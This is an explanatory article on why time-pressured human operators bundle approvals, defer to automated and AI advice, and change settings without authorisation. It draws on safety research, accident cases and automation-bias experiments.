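# How operators under time pressure bundle decisions, follow AI recommendations and change settings without authorisation

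## What are the three shortcuts, and which safeguards do they affect?

Many technical systems depend on a person, called an operator, to stop errors before they cause harm. Pilots compare warnings with their instruments, plant controllers answer alarms, targeting officers review proposed strikes, and software developers approve commands before an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks) runs them. These checks are safeguards, a term that also covers rules and protective devices. Operators who have too little time often shorten the checks, with results that range from good to very bad.

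In an invented case, a night supervisor at a water company takes three common shortcuts. She approves requests from repair crews to open or close valves. Under the procedure, she must decide on each request separately, after checking the network map to see which streets would lose pressure. Software ranks the requests by risk. After a main bursts, forty requests are waiting. She selects the thirty with the lowest risk scores and approves them with one click. She takes the other ten in the software's order and accepts its recommendation on each without opening the map. An alarm that sounds whenever pressure differs from normal by 5 per cent keeps interrupting her, so she raises the threshold to 15 per cent, which only the duty engineer is authorised to do.

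### The shortcuts and their safeguards

Bundling is deciding several items in one act, such as approving thirty requests with one click, when the procedure calls for a separate decision on each. It weakens separate review, which is valuable because it can catch the rare item that looks like the others but differs in a way that matters. An operator who follows a rule that allows routine items to be approved in batches, or only a sample to be inspected, is not bundling, however little attention each item gets.

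The supervisor defers on the last ten requests. Deference means accepting a machine's recommendation without an independent check, and it weakens independent judgement. The company has only the software's opinion on each valve, though it believes it has a person's as well. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats a decision as in effect automated if the person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Deference can still give the right answer, and usually will if the software is good.

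Raising the alarm threshold is an unauthorised change, which means altering a setting, limit or protection without the required approval. The safeguard it affects is the controlled setting, a limit that someone chose in calmer conditions and that only certain people may change. Unlike a bad batch approval, which affects only the items in the batch, a new threshold stays in force until someone restores it, and the next shift may not know it was changed.

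Each of these acts makes the next one easier. The supervisor could assemble her batch in seconds only because the software had already sorted the requests, so bundling them meant deferring to it. She opened none of the thirty, so she had no chance to notice that the ranking was wrong about one of them. A pressure drop that might have exposed the bad approval now has to be three times as large to sound the alarm. The sequence can also run in reverse, because once the alarm goes quiet, the software appears to be doing well and the supervisor has more reason to trust its next ranking.

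### Time pressure as a ratio

Time pressure has a simple measure:

time pressure = time required ÷ time available

Suppose 60 requests arrive each hour and each takes three minutes to check properly. That is 180 minutes of work per hour, so the ratio of work to one reviewer's available time is 180 ÷ 60 = 3. A lone reviewer can check 20 requests properly or give all 60 one minute each. If she checks 20 and leaves the rest waiting, the queue grows by 40 an hour and reaches 320 by the end of an eight-hour shift. Two more reviewers would bring the ratio down to 1, but none of the three would have any spare time. The number of bad requests that get through under each choice depends on how fast detection falls as reviews get shorter, which the ratio does not measure.

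The ratio of time needed to time available depends on the period measured. Twelve requests in an hour need 36 minutes, a comfortable ratio of 0.6, but if ten of them arrive within the same ten minutes, the ratio for those minutes is 3. Time-line analysis addresses this. Hanover College's *Measuring or Predicting Workload* describes it as comparing time spent with time available throughout a task such as a flight, where 100 per cent means the operator has no time left over.

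Two studies support the ratio as a measure of load. *Combining time and intensity effects in assessing operator information processing load* presents a model in which the ratio of the time needed to process information to the time allowed for a decision determines both how loaded people feel and how well they perform. The model was tested in a simulation of air traffic control. *Operator work load* reports a trial of three measures on a large interactive computer system. Two of them, the ratio for each subtask and the operators' own ratings of time stress, proved significant and easy to use. The ratio is difficult to calculate outside a laboratory because few workplaces have timed how long a proper check takes.

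A high ratio can come from a deadline of seconds or from production pressure, a lasting demand for output or punctuality. Production pressure affected Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, which EDPS attributes partly to performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. No single notice had to go out within a minute, but the targets limited how long staff could spend on each one.

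Each shortcut lowers the ratio by reducing the time required, which is the number of decisions multiplied by the minutes each one needs. Bundling turns thirty decisions into one, deference cuts the minutes spent on each decision, and a wider alarm threshold reduces the number of events that reach the operator. Any of them can bring a ratio of 3 back to 1 without another reviewer or a longer deadline. The result looks like good work to a manager who watches only the length of the queue.

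### Errors in following advice

Operators who defer to automation can make a commission error, by acting on wrong advice, or an omission error, by failing to act because the automation raised no alert. Both stem from automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its accuracy and the other evidence justify. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes it as using automated cues as a shortcut in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing".

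In *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA, Skitka measured both errors in 80 students who performed simulated flying tasks. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed action and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right.

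Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. They also followed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 against 83.68, because they did better on the 88 ordinary events. Subtracting those events from the totals shows that, on the 12 events where the aid failed, the students who had it were right about 5.6 times and the others about 11.8 times. The assisted students put the aid's accuracy at about 82 per cent when it was really 94, so blind faith does not explain the gap. The experiment does not show what a shorter deadline would do, because Skitka varied the presence of the aid and kept the timing the same.

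The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material using AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. Extra work takes time, so the finding is relevant to hurried operators, although effort is not the same as time pressure. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that time constraints can either worsen or reduce automation bias.

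The opposite failure is under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that is right. Hurried operators can do this too, for instance by dismissing every warning unread to save time. Counting only the times people followed bad advice would therefore be misleading, because an operator who ignored all advice would appear to make no errors.

### Slips, mistakes and violations

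An operator may depart from a procedure deliberately or by accident. The psychologist James Reason sorts errors by intention in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. In a slip, the action does not go as planned, as when a doctor means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong, as when a doctor uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney trouble. The next chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, describes a violation as usually a deliberate departure from a safety rule by someone who intends no harm.

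The water supervisor's batch approval could be a slip, a mistake or a violation. If she meant to approve one request but hit the wrong button, she made a slip. If she believed the procedure allowed batches for low-risk work, she made a mistake. She committed a violation only if she knew the rule and set it aside. The approval log would look the same in all three cases. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), warns that people often misread mistakes caused by poor training as violations. Deference fits these categories least well, because many procedures require the operator to "review" a recommendation without specifying what a review must include, so an operator who glances at the screen and agrees may not have broken any rule.

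HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* uses "situational violation" for rule-breaking caused by job pressures such as too little time or too few staff. It also cites a study of Dutch railways in which 95 per cent of the workforce thought that work could not finish on time if everyone followed all the rules. Nobody tested this belief by timing the work.

Pressures other than time can have the same effect. British Rail forbade shunters, the workers who coupled wagons, to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed at the moment of contact, so the shunter had to stand there to do the job. More time would not have helped, because the rule did not fit the equipment. According to Reason, an unacceptable number of shunters died each year in British Rail's last days. He adds that the violation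 itself need not hurt anyone, and that deaths are often caused by an error made during it.

### Approving and monitoring

The effect of time pressure also depends on the operator's role. *Principles into Practice*, a British resource on the ethics of military AI, distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must authorise each stage, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. When an approver does nothing, no item proceeds and the queue visibly grows, so an overloaded approver is prone to commission errors, clearing items that should have been stopped. An overloaded monitor is prone to omission errors, because the system carries on unless the monitor intervenes.

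For a monitor, the time available runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the last moment when stepping in would help. If the sign takes twenty seconds to understand and harm follows in ten, the ratio of time needed to time available is 2, even with one item on the screen. Bundling blurs the roles of approver and monitor. A supervisor who approves thirty requests at once is still formally the approver, but the valves will now move unless she happens to notice a problem.

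Some writers would drop terms like "human in the loop". An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that they falsely imply continuous human oversight at the tactical level, which even existing conventional weapons do not have. That criticism of the label is fair, but the important facts in a given case are which actions needed a person's consent and how long that person had to give or refuse it.

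### Four questions for any case

Accounts of accidents often describe operators who were rushed and broke the rules, but don't explain how the two are connected. Readers can test the connection by asking whether time was short, what the rule required, what the operator did, and whether breaking the rule contributed to the outcome.

The evidence from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster is clearer on time pressure than on whether the operators acted without authorisation. They were trying to finish a series of electrical tests in what Reason calls a "diminishing window of opportunity", so they were short of time, though on the scale of a test schedule rather than seconds. According to HSE, they should have abandoned the test when power fell to a dangerously low level. Instead they carried on and shut down one safety system after another. Reason argues that these acts made the explosions inevitable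 and that the operators apparently did not understand the reactor's physics. On that account, the acts were deliberate violations based on a mistake, though HSE describes the causes as much debated. Whether the operators lacked authorisation is even less clear, because the test plan itself provided for disconnecting the emergency core cooling system. An operator who followed that part of the plan made a dangerous change that someone else had decided on.

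The answer to the fourth question can also favour the operator. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, everyone was supposed to gather in the galley under the emergency procedure. The galley was high on the platform, in the path of a later fireball, and most of those who obeyed died. A group of divers ignored the instruction, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat by rope and ladder.

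## Why do competent operators take shortcuts when time is short?

Experienced operators with good records take these shortcuts, so ignorance and carelessness cannot fully explain them. Some researchers study how working habits move away from written rules over months or years. Psychologists who study automation look at the moment when a person accepts or questions a recommendation. Skipping a check may also sometimes be the right decision, as a short calculation can show.

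### Drift towards the limit of safe work

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which an accident may happen. Within these boundaries, people are free to choose their methods. They constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules.

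The variations stop being random as staff discover which methods take less effort and managers favour the ones that cost less. Both pressures move work away from overload and economic failure, and so towards the limit of safety, even if nobody decides to be unsafe. In the invented water company, a supervisor who skips the map for one quiet street saves three minutes, hears no complaint and skips it again the next night. If her manager then sets staffing levels by how fast the queue clears, a full check of every request will no longer fit into the shift.

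Having several safeguards makes the drift harder to notice. When someone weakens one safeguard, the others still prevent harm, so that person sees no effect. How much one person can safely skip also depends on what colleagues elsewhere have skipped. Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. His diagram of the causes includes overloaded trucks, excess passengers, a changed docking procedure, the crew's working patterns and time pressure from operations managers. People in separate departments made these decisions to save money or time in their own area, and none of them could see how the decisions combined.

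Rasmussen concludes that a written procedure is an unreliable standard for judging behaviour. People who write instructions usually have one task in mind, but operators have several under way at once. Even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions, and Rasmussen finds their violations "quite rational, given the actual work load and timing constraints". Civil servants can stage a strike by following every rule. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by following common practice.

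The theory predicts which way a workplace will drift, but not how fast it is drifting or how close it is to the limit. Accident reports are a weak test of the theory, because investigators rarely visit workplaces that drifted for years without an accident. Rasmussen predicts that if engineers widen the safety margin, people will probably adapt until they have used it up. He thinks it more promising to show operators where the limit is and let them practise working near it.

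### Efficiency against thoroughness

Drift can take years, but operators also make trade-offs from minute to minute. Hollnagel's *The ETTO Principle* (2013) describes an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, in which people almost always balance the time and effort they spend preparing an action against what they spend carrying it out. They cannot maximise both efficiency and thoroughness. An operator who prepares too little may overlook a precondition or see only what she expected to see, while one who prepares too much neglects waiting tasks and misses new events.

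Hollnagel, a safety researcher, gives an example from the approach to Frankfurt airport. A controller's standard message to an arriving flight takes about 4.7 seconds, while a clipped version takes about 3.0. Each arrival needs about 14 transmissions, and more than 50 flights arrive in a peak hour, so controllers make at least 700 transmissions. Standard messages would take about 55 minutes of that hour, not counting the time pilots need to read them back, while clipped messages would take 35. Hollnagel assumes a saving of only one second per message, which would still free more than 11 minutes an hour. But clipped messages lose the standard wording that helps pilots notice when they have misheard.

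His list of common shortcuts includes "looks fine", "normally OK, no need to check" and the belief that someone else has checked or will check. For example, a repair crew may send in a doubtful request because it expects the supervisor to catch any mistake, while the supervisor approves it because he or she assumes the crew has looked at the valve.

Surfing Complexity's *Caveat promptor* (2025) applies the same trade-off to software developers who use AI agents. The agents write large amounts of code that always looks plausible but is sometimes wrong, so someone must decide how thoroughly to review it.

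Hollnagel argues that trading off efficiency against thoroughness is never wrong in itself, because the same habits produce both the many successes and the few failures. People usually judge the trade-off by its result, and expect thoroughness from an operator once hindsight has shown that efficiency was a mistake. This is a useful warning to investigators, but it makes the principle hard to refute, because any fast operator can be said to have chosen efficiency and any slow one thoroughness. To be testable, the principle must predict which checks people will drop and at what level of load.

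### How a departure becomes normal

René Amalberti and colleagues described in 2006 how small violations grow into accepted practice. *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?* (English and Vincent, 2026) restates the model for hospitals. The process begins with minor departures from procedure, which staff and managers often see as efficient. Under pressure, these become more frequent and turn into informal workarounds. Staff at first know they are taking a risk, and may return to good practice if the pressure eases. If the pressure continues, the workarounds become entrenched and larger departures follow. When no patient is visibly harmed, or nobody measures harm, the risk goes unnoticed.

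Amalberti's group called the early stage "Borderline Tolerated Conditions of Use" and the dangerous one the "Forbidden Space". English and Vincent dispute the second label. They argue that staff in many poorly resourced hospitals work in that space every day because they have no alternative. For example, a junior doctor may be treating a child with life-threatening anaemia from malaria after the screened blood has run out. The doctor must either transfuse blood that nobody has tested for viruses or give no transfusion. English and Vincent prefer to speak of risks that the health system tolerates, since blaming the doctor would not fix the shortage.

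They also describe five zones of worsening care, with examples from neonatal units. In the second zone, staff plan their departures from usual care, for instance by taking fewer measurements from stable babies who meet agreed criteria. In the third, they miss checks on feeding tube position. By the fifth, babies share incubators and doctors review them only after they deteriorate. The second zone shows that a hospital short of time can decide openly which checks to reduce.

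The sociologist Diane Vaughan identified a related process, which she called "normalisation of deviance", in the history of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart in 1986 after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, but the shuttle had returned safely each time, and they and their managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan found that managers had followed the official review process while their idea of acceptable damage gradually changed. She did not find that they had knowingly broken rules to meet the launch schedule. On her account, an operator may sincerely deny having taken a shortcut.

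Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, used the term "practical drift" for the way local practice gradually moves away from written rules. He studied a 1994 incident in which US fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Each unit had adapted the rules to its own daily work, which did little harm while the units rarely dealt with one another. When they suddenly had to coordinate, each assumed the others were following the written plan.

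Smaller examples are common in medicine. Relias Media's *Banja*, an article on medical shortcuts, cites a study in which about 17 per cent of anaesthesiologists removed blood pressure or heart monitoring cables before the patient woke. Wiig et al. argue in *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance* that staff can overlook signs of risk that have become part of normal practice, and that patients and families may still notice them.

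When harm is rare, a long record without it is weak evidence that a shortcut is safe. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* found that community pharmacy staff broke procedures to work efficiently, fit in with colleagues and protect patients, and that most violations turned out well. The paper cites Hollnagel's argument that people would abandon a routine if they judged that it consistently and significantly raised the risk. But people can only judge what they see. Hollnagel's slides include the case of a saw operator who lost his thumb after pushing boards past the blade by hand more than 1,500 times without injury. If the chance of injury was 1 in 1,000 each time, a worker would still have a 22 per cent chance of getting through 1,500 boards unhurt.

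### Why people defer to a machine

Drift can explain why nobody opens the map any more, but not why an operator accepts a wrong recommendation when the evidence against it is on the next screen. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and gave attention the central role in explaining such errors. An operator with several tasks cannot watch everything. If the automated task has gone well so far, looking away from it does no visible harm, so the operator's attention moves to the tasks that still need manual work. The operator then reads the other instruments less often, or looks at them without taking in what they show. If the automation fails, the operator may miss the failure or act on bad advice. Usually it does not fail, so the habit of checking less grows stronger over time.

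*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) contrasts two explanations of why people follow wrong advice. The mental-shortcut explanation, from Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, is that people use the machine's output to save effort. The overtrust explanation is that people think the machine is more reliable than it is. The paper places Parasuraman and Manzey on the overtrust side because their review traces both complacency and bias to excessive trust, even though the mechanism it describes works through attention.

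The two explanations correspond to different behaviour. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when the operator never looks at the available evidence that the advice is wrong, and strong automation bias when the operator has looked at it and follows the advice anyway. Putting the map beside the recommendation might help an operator with the weak form, since it makes checking easier, but it would do little for one who has already read the map and trusts the ranking more.

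Lyell and colleagues' experiment, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, is an example of the weak form. In it, 120 final-year medical students prescribed medicines on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

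Operators may also trust automation too much. Dzindolet and colleagues found that most people expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, people trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. But overtrust cannot explain every case, since students in Skitka's study followed bad advice from an aid they underrated. Later work by Skitka and colleagues found only a weak link between commission errors and a belief that computers make better decisions, although the link had been strong in an earlier study where contrary information was easy to get. The researchers concluded that effort and vigilance matter more as information becomes harder to get.

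That conclusion matters for hurried operators because a short deadline makes all information harder to obtain. Jovchevski and colleagues go further and do not count some hurried errors as automation bias. By their definition, an operator is biased only if she could have recognised the contrary evidence with the effort and expertise her role requires. If an unreasonable workload prevented her from recognising it, her error has another cause. A supervisor with three times as much work as she has time for may therefore look biased in the approval log when she is overloaded, and training her to be more sceptical would not give her more time.

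### When skipping a check is rational

Accepting advice without checking it can also be a sensible use of time. A check pays when:

probability of error × loss from an error > cost of the check

Suppose approving a bad request causes a loss equal to 10,000 minutes of work, and a supervisor's check takes three minutes and always catches the error. If 1 request in 1,000 is bad, each check saves 10 minutes on average and is worth making. If only 1 in 10,000 is bad, a check saves one minute on average, which is less time than it takes. The break-even rate is 3 in 10,000. If the supervisor catches only a quarter of bad requests, a check at the 1-in-1,000 rate saves 2.5 minutes on average and is no longer worth making.

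Each check takes up more people's time when there is a queue, because everyone in it has to wait. If a minute of a repair crew's time is worth as much as a minute of the supervisor's, the total time lost to a three-minute check is three minutes for her plus three for every crew in the queue, including the one whose request she is examining.

| Crews in the queue | Cost of one check | Checking pays if more than this share of requests is bad |
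|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes | 1 in 1,667 |
| 2 | 9 minutes | 1 in 1,111 |
| 3 | 12 minutes | 1 in 833 |
| 40 | 123 minutes | 1 in 81 |

If 1 request in 1,000 is bad, checking a request saves more time on average than it takes when up to two crews are waiting, but not when three or more are. Checking all forty in turn would use up 2,580 minutes of people's time, including 2,460 minutes of crews' waiting. Approving all forty unread would lose an expected 400 minutes, so on these figures she should approve them unread.

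But the answer depends heavily on how much is lost while the crews wait. If they can do other jobs in the meantime, nothing is lost, and checking all forty takes 120 minutes of the supervisor's time and saves 400. An operator who treats every queue as urgent will skip checks worth making, and she cannot tell from the number on the screen which kind of queue she has.

She also has to know the error rate. If she handles 60 requests an hour and 1 in 1,000 is bad, an eight-hour shift has a 62 per cent chance of containing no bad requests. Several such shifts in a row would feel like proof that checking is pointless, even though the simple calculation favours checking at that rate. Once she stops checking, she also stops collecting the evidence that could correct her estimate. The formula leaves out this evidence, which gives a check some value beyond the error it might catch.

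The operator and the public may also bear different losses from a mistake. Suppose a bad approval loses the public 10,000 minutes, while the reprimand and extra paperwork are as bad for the supervisor as losing 1,000. If 1 request in 1,000 is bad, a three-minute check saves the public 10 minutes on average but saves her only one. It is therefore rational for her to skip the check, even though this is bad for the public. Complaints from waiting crews strengthen her incentive to skip it, because they reach her the same night.

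Following a machine's recommendation can further reduce the operator's own loss, since she can point to it if things go wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think software for predicting reoffending was particularly reliable but still preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. These people did not trust the software too much, so correcting their beliefs about it would not change what they did.

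### Is it bias or reasonable reliance?

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that following a machine is sometimes rational, especially when it clearly outperforms people at something they cannot check in a reasonable time. They then consider a sceptic who argues that an expert who forms a view, feels unsure of it and adopts the machine's answer may be reasoning well, and that if every supposed case of strong automation bias is like this, the bias does not exist.

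They reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's performance justifies, however confident the person feels. Their example is a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. A scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people with such incomes, but he follows it because it has usually been right. His low confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to doubt the system here.

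The example is persuasive because of what the officer knew beforehand. A bad outcome alone would prove little, since someone who sensibly follows a system that is right 94 per cent of the time will still be wrong 6 per cent of the time. To tell bias from reasonable reliance, an observer has to ask whether the operator could have spotted those errors with an acceptable amount of time and effort. Skitka's students could have done so by reading the other instruments.

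Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which people saw a partner's record and then decided whether to cooperate. Of those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice and 44 per cent did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. People do override their own judgement to follow AI advice, but showing that they were wrong to do so would require a measure of how good the advice was.

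### What should happen when a deadline tightens?

The theories overlap, but they lead to different expectations about a shorter deadline.

| Explanation | Expected effect of a shorter deadline |
|---|---|
| Drift (Rasmussen) | Repeated tightening moves everyday practice towards the safe limit |
| Efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (Hollnagel) | People prepare less straight away |
| Tolerated violations (Amalberti) | Violations increase, then fade after brief pressure but persist after long pressure |
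| Normalisation of deviance (Vaughan) | People apply standards that past successes have already loosened |
| Practical drift (Snook) | Groups fall back on local habits and misjudge what other groups will do |
| Attention (Parasuraman and Manzey) | People look at less of the other evidence, especially when tasks compete |
| Overtrust | People follow wrong advice about as often as before, since their opinion of the machine has not changed |
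| Rational checking | People drop the checks that save least for each minute spent |

Some evidence supports the immediate increase in violations. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes a survey in which staff who gave medicines at two highly regarded children's hospitals reported that violations were more likely in emergencies than in routine work. The two hospitals did not differ. However, the survey relied on self-reports, and emergencies involve higher stakes and more distraction as well as less time.

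The evidence on why operators follow AI advice is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues found that a deadline did not make pathologists adopt wrong AI advice more often, though it made the resulting errors larger. The unchanged frequency fits the view that trust is the cause, but the larger errors suggest that time matters too. A review by Lyell and Coiera weakens the attention account. It found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as reading a scan, so the bias cannot require competition between tasks.

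The slower processes are harder to test because a researcher would have to follow a workplace through months of rising and falling pressure. Vaughan and Snook each reconstructed a single disaster, which can show how a process worked but not how often it happens. English and Vincent argue on theoretical grounds that workarounds may recede when pressure eases, but they do not measure this.

In the hospital survey, staff reported the most violations in checking the patient's identity, fewer in matching the medicine to the patient's record and the fewest in documenting the dose. This order would be surprising if they were rationally dropping the least valuable checks first, because giving a medicine to the wrong child can be fatal. Staff may have judged this risk to be tiny with children they knew well. They may also have taken more care to document doses because managers could later find a missing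 entry in the record but not a skipped identity check.

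## Does a shorter deadline make people follow automated advice more often?

A laboratory experiment, unlike the hospital survey, can change only the time limit and record what people do. In several experiments, people with less time relied more on automated advice, but the increase was usually small, and in others reliance stayed the same or fell. Greater reliance did not always lead to more errors, because good advice helps most when people have no time to work out the answer.

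Reliance is broader than deference because it covers any use of advice, whether or not the operator checks it. Some researchers count how often people accept wrong advice. Others count how often people change their answers after seeing advice, or measure how far their estimates move towards the machine's. Only the first measure captures commission errors, because an operator who changes more of her answers may be correcting more of her own mistakes.

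### Errors without a deadline comparison

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick's 1999 experiment with 80 students did not vary the deadline, but it shows how common errors can be with an automated aid. Students who had the aid followed about 65 per cent of its wrong prompts, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), and missed far more unannounced events than students without it.

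When a gauge entered the red zone, the students had ten seconds to press the button before the gauge returned to normal and they missed the event. This limit was the same with and without the aid, so it cannot explain the difference between the groups. The aid also didn't free much attention for other work. Students who had it were no better at tracking the target with the joystick, and they found the task just as difficult. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

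Students working at a fixed pace followed bad advice about two times in three, and any effect of a tighter deadline comes on top of that baseline. So when a hurried operator follows bad advice, the hurry may have had little to do with it.

### Experiments in which reliance rose

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to use an automated aid to detect targets in a simulated drone mission. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

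*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) follows up a related experiment by Rice and Keller. In that experiment, operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, and so did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they complied with it and matched or beat its performance. A deadline can therefore reduce under-reliance. The 2013 study found that this benefit was smaller when targets were easy to find.

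A military planning experiment gives weaker evidence. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions and tightened the time requirements towards the end. The planners then used the automation more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. Using the automation more often does not necessarily mean accepting its answers unchecked. Practice with the system may also have contributed to the increase, because the time pressure always came late.

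In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) directly measured how often people accepted bad advice. Online participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. Each puzzle listed the alien's symptoms and the rules linking symptoms to medicines, so participants could always work out the best answer from the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, a correct but second-best one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. It scored 70 per cent, with half marks for second-best answers.

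In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, some participants worked without a timer. Others saw a countdown for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle, which turned red at zero, although they could continue. When the AI's recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, people with timers gave the same answer as the AI 59 per cent of the time when its recommendation was wrong or second-best, compared with 41 per cent for people without them. When participants had to answer before seeing the recommendation, the gap was smaller, at 44 per cent with timers and 36 per cent without.

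This is the clearest evidence that a deadline makes people accept more bad advice, but the harm was limited. Under time pressure, the average score fell from 77 to 74 per cent when the recommendation was shown first, and from 66 to 51 per cent without any AI. The AI therefore raised scores by 11 points without time pressure and by 23 points with it. The measure of accepting bad advice counts every match with the AI's answer, and some participants may have chosen the same second-best medicine on their own.

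In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When bad advice was shown first, they accepted it 51 per cent of the time without timers and 56 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people who had worked with timers kept working faster after the timers were removed, which would have narrowed the difference. If the same happens at work, operators may not return to careful checking on a quiet afternoon after a rushed morning.

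In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) gave 129 people a task like a passport check. Participants saw pairs of unfamiliar faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They gave a first answer after the photographs disappeared, then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system and gave a final answer with no time limit. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

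After seeing the system's verdict, participants changed their answer on 17.7 per cent of pairs in the two-second condition and 14.8 per cent in the ten-second condition. Part of this increase was predictable, because people make more mistakes in their first answers when they see a pair for less time, so they disagree with an accurate system more often. If people switch in half of all conflicts, they will change 15 answers when there are 30 conflicts and 20 when there are 40, even though they are equally willing to defer in both cases.

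Hua and colleagues had predicted that hurried participants would also accept more of the system's errors, but they found no significant increase. The system made only two errors at each time limit, so an increase would have been hard to detect. For the face pairs the system got wrong, seeing its verdict cut participants' accuracy by 44 per cent of the starting level at the two-second limit, 45 per cent at five seconds and 31 per cent at ten. In an earlier experiment by the same team, which used an easier set of faces, the effects were in the predicted direction but not significant.

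Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. Across all three time limits, the system's verdicts raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, about halfway to the 92.3 per cent that participants would have reached by always following the advice.

### The pathology experiment

Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on trained professionals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis of the same data.

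The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one specialist who was not a doctor, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Pathologists do this routinely because some genetic tests can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. The estimates came from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others. In each round, participants saw a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

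An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts changed their estimate from one side of 25 per cent to the other to agree with it. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, or about 7 per cent of the 560. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, because the 560 also include cases where the AI was right or the expert was wrong at first.

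Experts gave up a right answer for a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates in each case. These numbers are too small to rule out an effect. Treating each estimate as independent gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so time pressure could have raised the true rate from 7 to 11 per cent or lowered it to 3.

The errors did look more serious under time pressure. When experts gave up a right answer, their final estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and it could have arisen by chance because the errors varied widely and there were only 19 cases in each condition.

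There is firmer evidence that the countdown gave the AI's estimate more influence. For each image, the researchers calculated:

reliance = distance from first to final estimate ÷ (distance from first to final estimate + distance from final estimate to the AI's)

An expert who first estimated 20 per cent, then saw the AI's figure of 40 and settled on 35 would score 15 ÷ (15 + 5) = 0.75. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In a regression model, the weight of the AI's figure in the final estimate also rose under time pressure, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

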